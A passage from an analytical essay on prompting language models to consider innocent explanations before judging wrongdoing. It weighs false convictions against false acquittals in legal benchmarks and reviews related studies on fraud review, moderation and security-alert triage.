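These errors look like a small model failing to match its verdict to its reasoning, rather than a persuasive defence helping guilty people. Jeong and Lee say the problem is much rarer in the commercial models. A program that checked each verdict against its reasoning could catch many of these errors, but it might also reverse some correct acquittals. If Qwen also acquitted innocent defendants by contradicting its own reasoning, part of its low false guilty rate is luck. The published breakdown covers only the guilty defendants,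 so it can't show whether this happened.

In assault cases, the model still tended to accept claims of self-defence when both people had been fighting. In fraud cases, it still tended to accept that the defendant hadn't intended to deceive anyone, although nothing in the facts supported this. A reviewer of company accounts might make the same mistake by accepting that "the supplier didn't mean to avoid the limit" without looking for a contract.

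*PROSE* also reran OBJECTION on its LeCaRD cases, where the charge fails only because the evidence is insufficient. Qwen3-8B's false guilty rate was 15% instead of 85%, but its false not-guilty rate was 38% instead of 4%.

### When the trade is worth making

Jeong and Lee defend the rise in false acquittals as deliberate, arguing that a false conviction is irreversible whereas a court can correct a false acquittal. They also say that the false guilty rate fell by substantially more than the false not-guilty rate rose. That is true of most of their results, but with Llama on ELAM the false guilty rate fell by 22.4 points and the false not-guilty rate rose by 21.6.

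Percentage points are also the wrong unit for this comparison, because the number of people affected depends on how many of the accused are guilty. Let *g* be the share who are guilty, with *c* and *m* again the costs of a false accusation and a missed case. With Qwen on CAIL, the defence spares 42.5% of innocent defendants and frees a further 30% of guilty ones, so it reduces the total cost when

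42.5 × (1 − *g*) × *c* > 30 × *g* × *m*

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the defence is worth adding when fewer than about 59% of the accused are guilty. The paper opens with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which raises the limit to about 93%. Above that limit, even someone who accepted the maxim would do better without the defence.

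In a company, usually a much smaller share of suspects are guilty. Of the 545 supplier accounts with the pattern of payments just under the limit, 50 were fraudulent. If a model made the same errors on those accounts as Qwen did on CAIL, it would accuse about 263 innocent suppliers and miss about two fraudulent ones without the defence. With the defence, it would accuse about 53 innocent suppliers and miss about 17 fraudulent ones. Accusing 210 fewer innocent suppliers would justify missing 15 more frauds unless a missed fraud were at least 14 times as bad as a false accusation. The legal error rates may not carry over to invoices, but the example shows why a defence that only raises the threshold for accusation can still be useful when most suspects are innocent.

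The claim that false acquittals are correctable is weaker outside a courtroom. A company can reinvestigate a supplier it has cleared, but only if somebody has a reason to look again.

### Fraud review, moderation and security alerts

Many uses of language models require judging wrongdoing without a trial. We found no study of fraud review, content moderation or agent tasks that directly tests telling a model to list innocent explanations before reaching a judgment. Several studies come close but measure something else.

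*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) had models imagine the most likely speaker and situation behind harmless comments they had wrongly flagged as toxic, then used the answers to study which topics the models associated with toxicity. It didn't ask for an innocent reading before the decision, so it can't show whether one would have prevented the mistake. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) varied the instructions to models advising on investments, and one instruction was to consider both benefits and risks. It compared the instructions only on high-risk scenarios, which can reveal missed warnings but not false accusations.

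Researchers could test the instruction properly with the fraud task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), where models look for fraudulent storefronts among innocent ones that resemble them, such as a sloppy kitchen with loyal regulars. In 11 of 16 runs, Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra froze all ten fraud rings but also 50 to 71 innocent storefronts. GPT-6 Astra made neither mistake in two runs on the version with more hints, so the task is possible. A prompt to look for innocent reasons for the refunds might stop models from freezing the sloppy kitchens, and researchers could check whether it also let guilty storefronts go by counting how many of the ten fraud rings the models still froze.

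More evidence comes from computer security, where most alerts from monitoring software have a harmless cause. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewed alerts together with facts that might explain them, such as an employee's role and usual hours. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts in which it could see signs of an attack. The model could evidently tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but a company that relied on it would have missed many real attacks.

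Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested a procedure more like OBJECTION. The first prompt has a model investigate an alert and propose to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. A second has a model challenge the proposal in a separate context, and a third has a model decide or ask for more evidence. The challenge can favour either side, but the third prompt requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This reverses a criminal court's burden of proof and suits a setting where a missed attack does far more harm than taking up a few minutes of an analyst's time.

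The procedure missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while five simpler methods each missed at least 40.4%. The published totals imply that it flagged only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, so it didn't improve by treating everything as an attack. Deciding in a separate context may matter, because the separate deciding prompt corrected 31 wrong proposals and spoiled none, whereas a model that used Self-Refine to review its own decision in the same context corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 right ones. But the procedure differed from the simpler methods in several ways, including how it gathered evidence, so these results don't show how much the challenge itself helped.

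The test was also easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web-server alert that never appeared among the harmless ones. A one-line rule that flagged those two kinds and dismissed everything else would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The supplier's three payments of $9,800 have no similar feature to separate wrongdoing from an innocent explanation.
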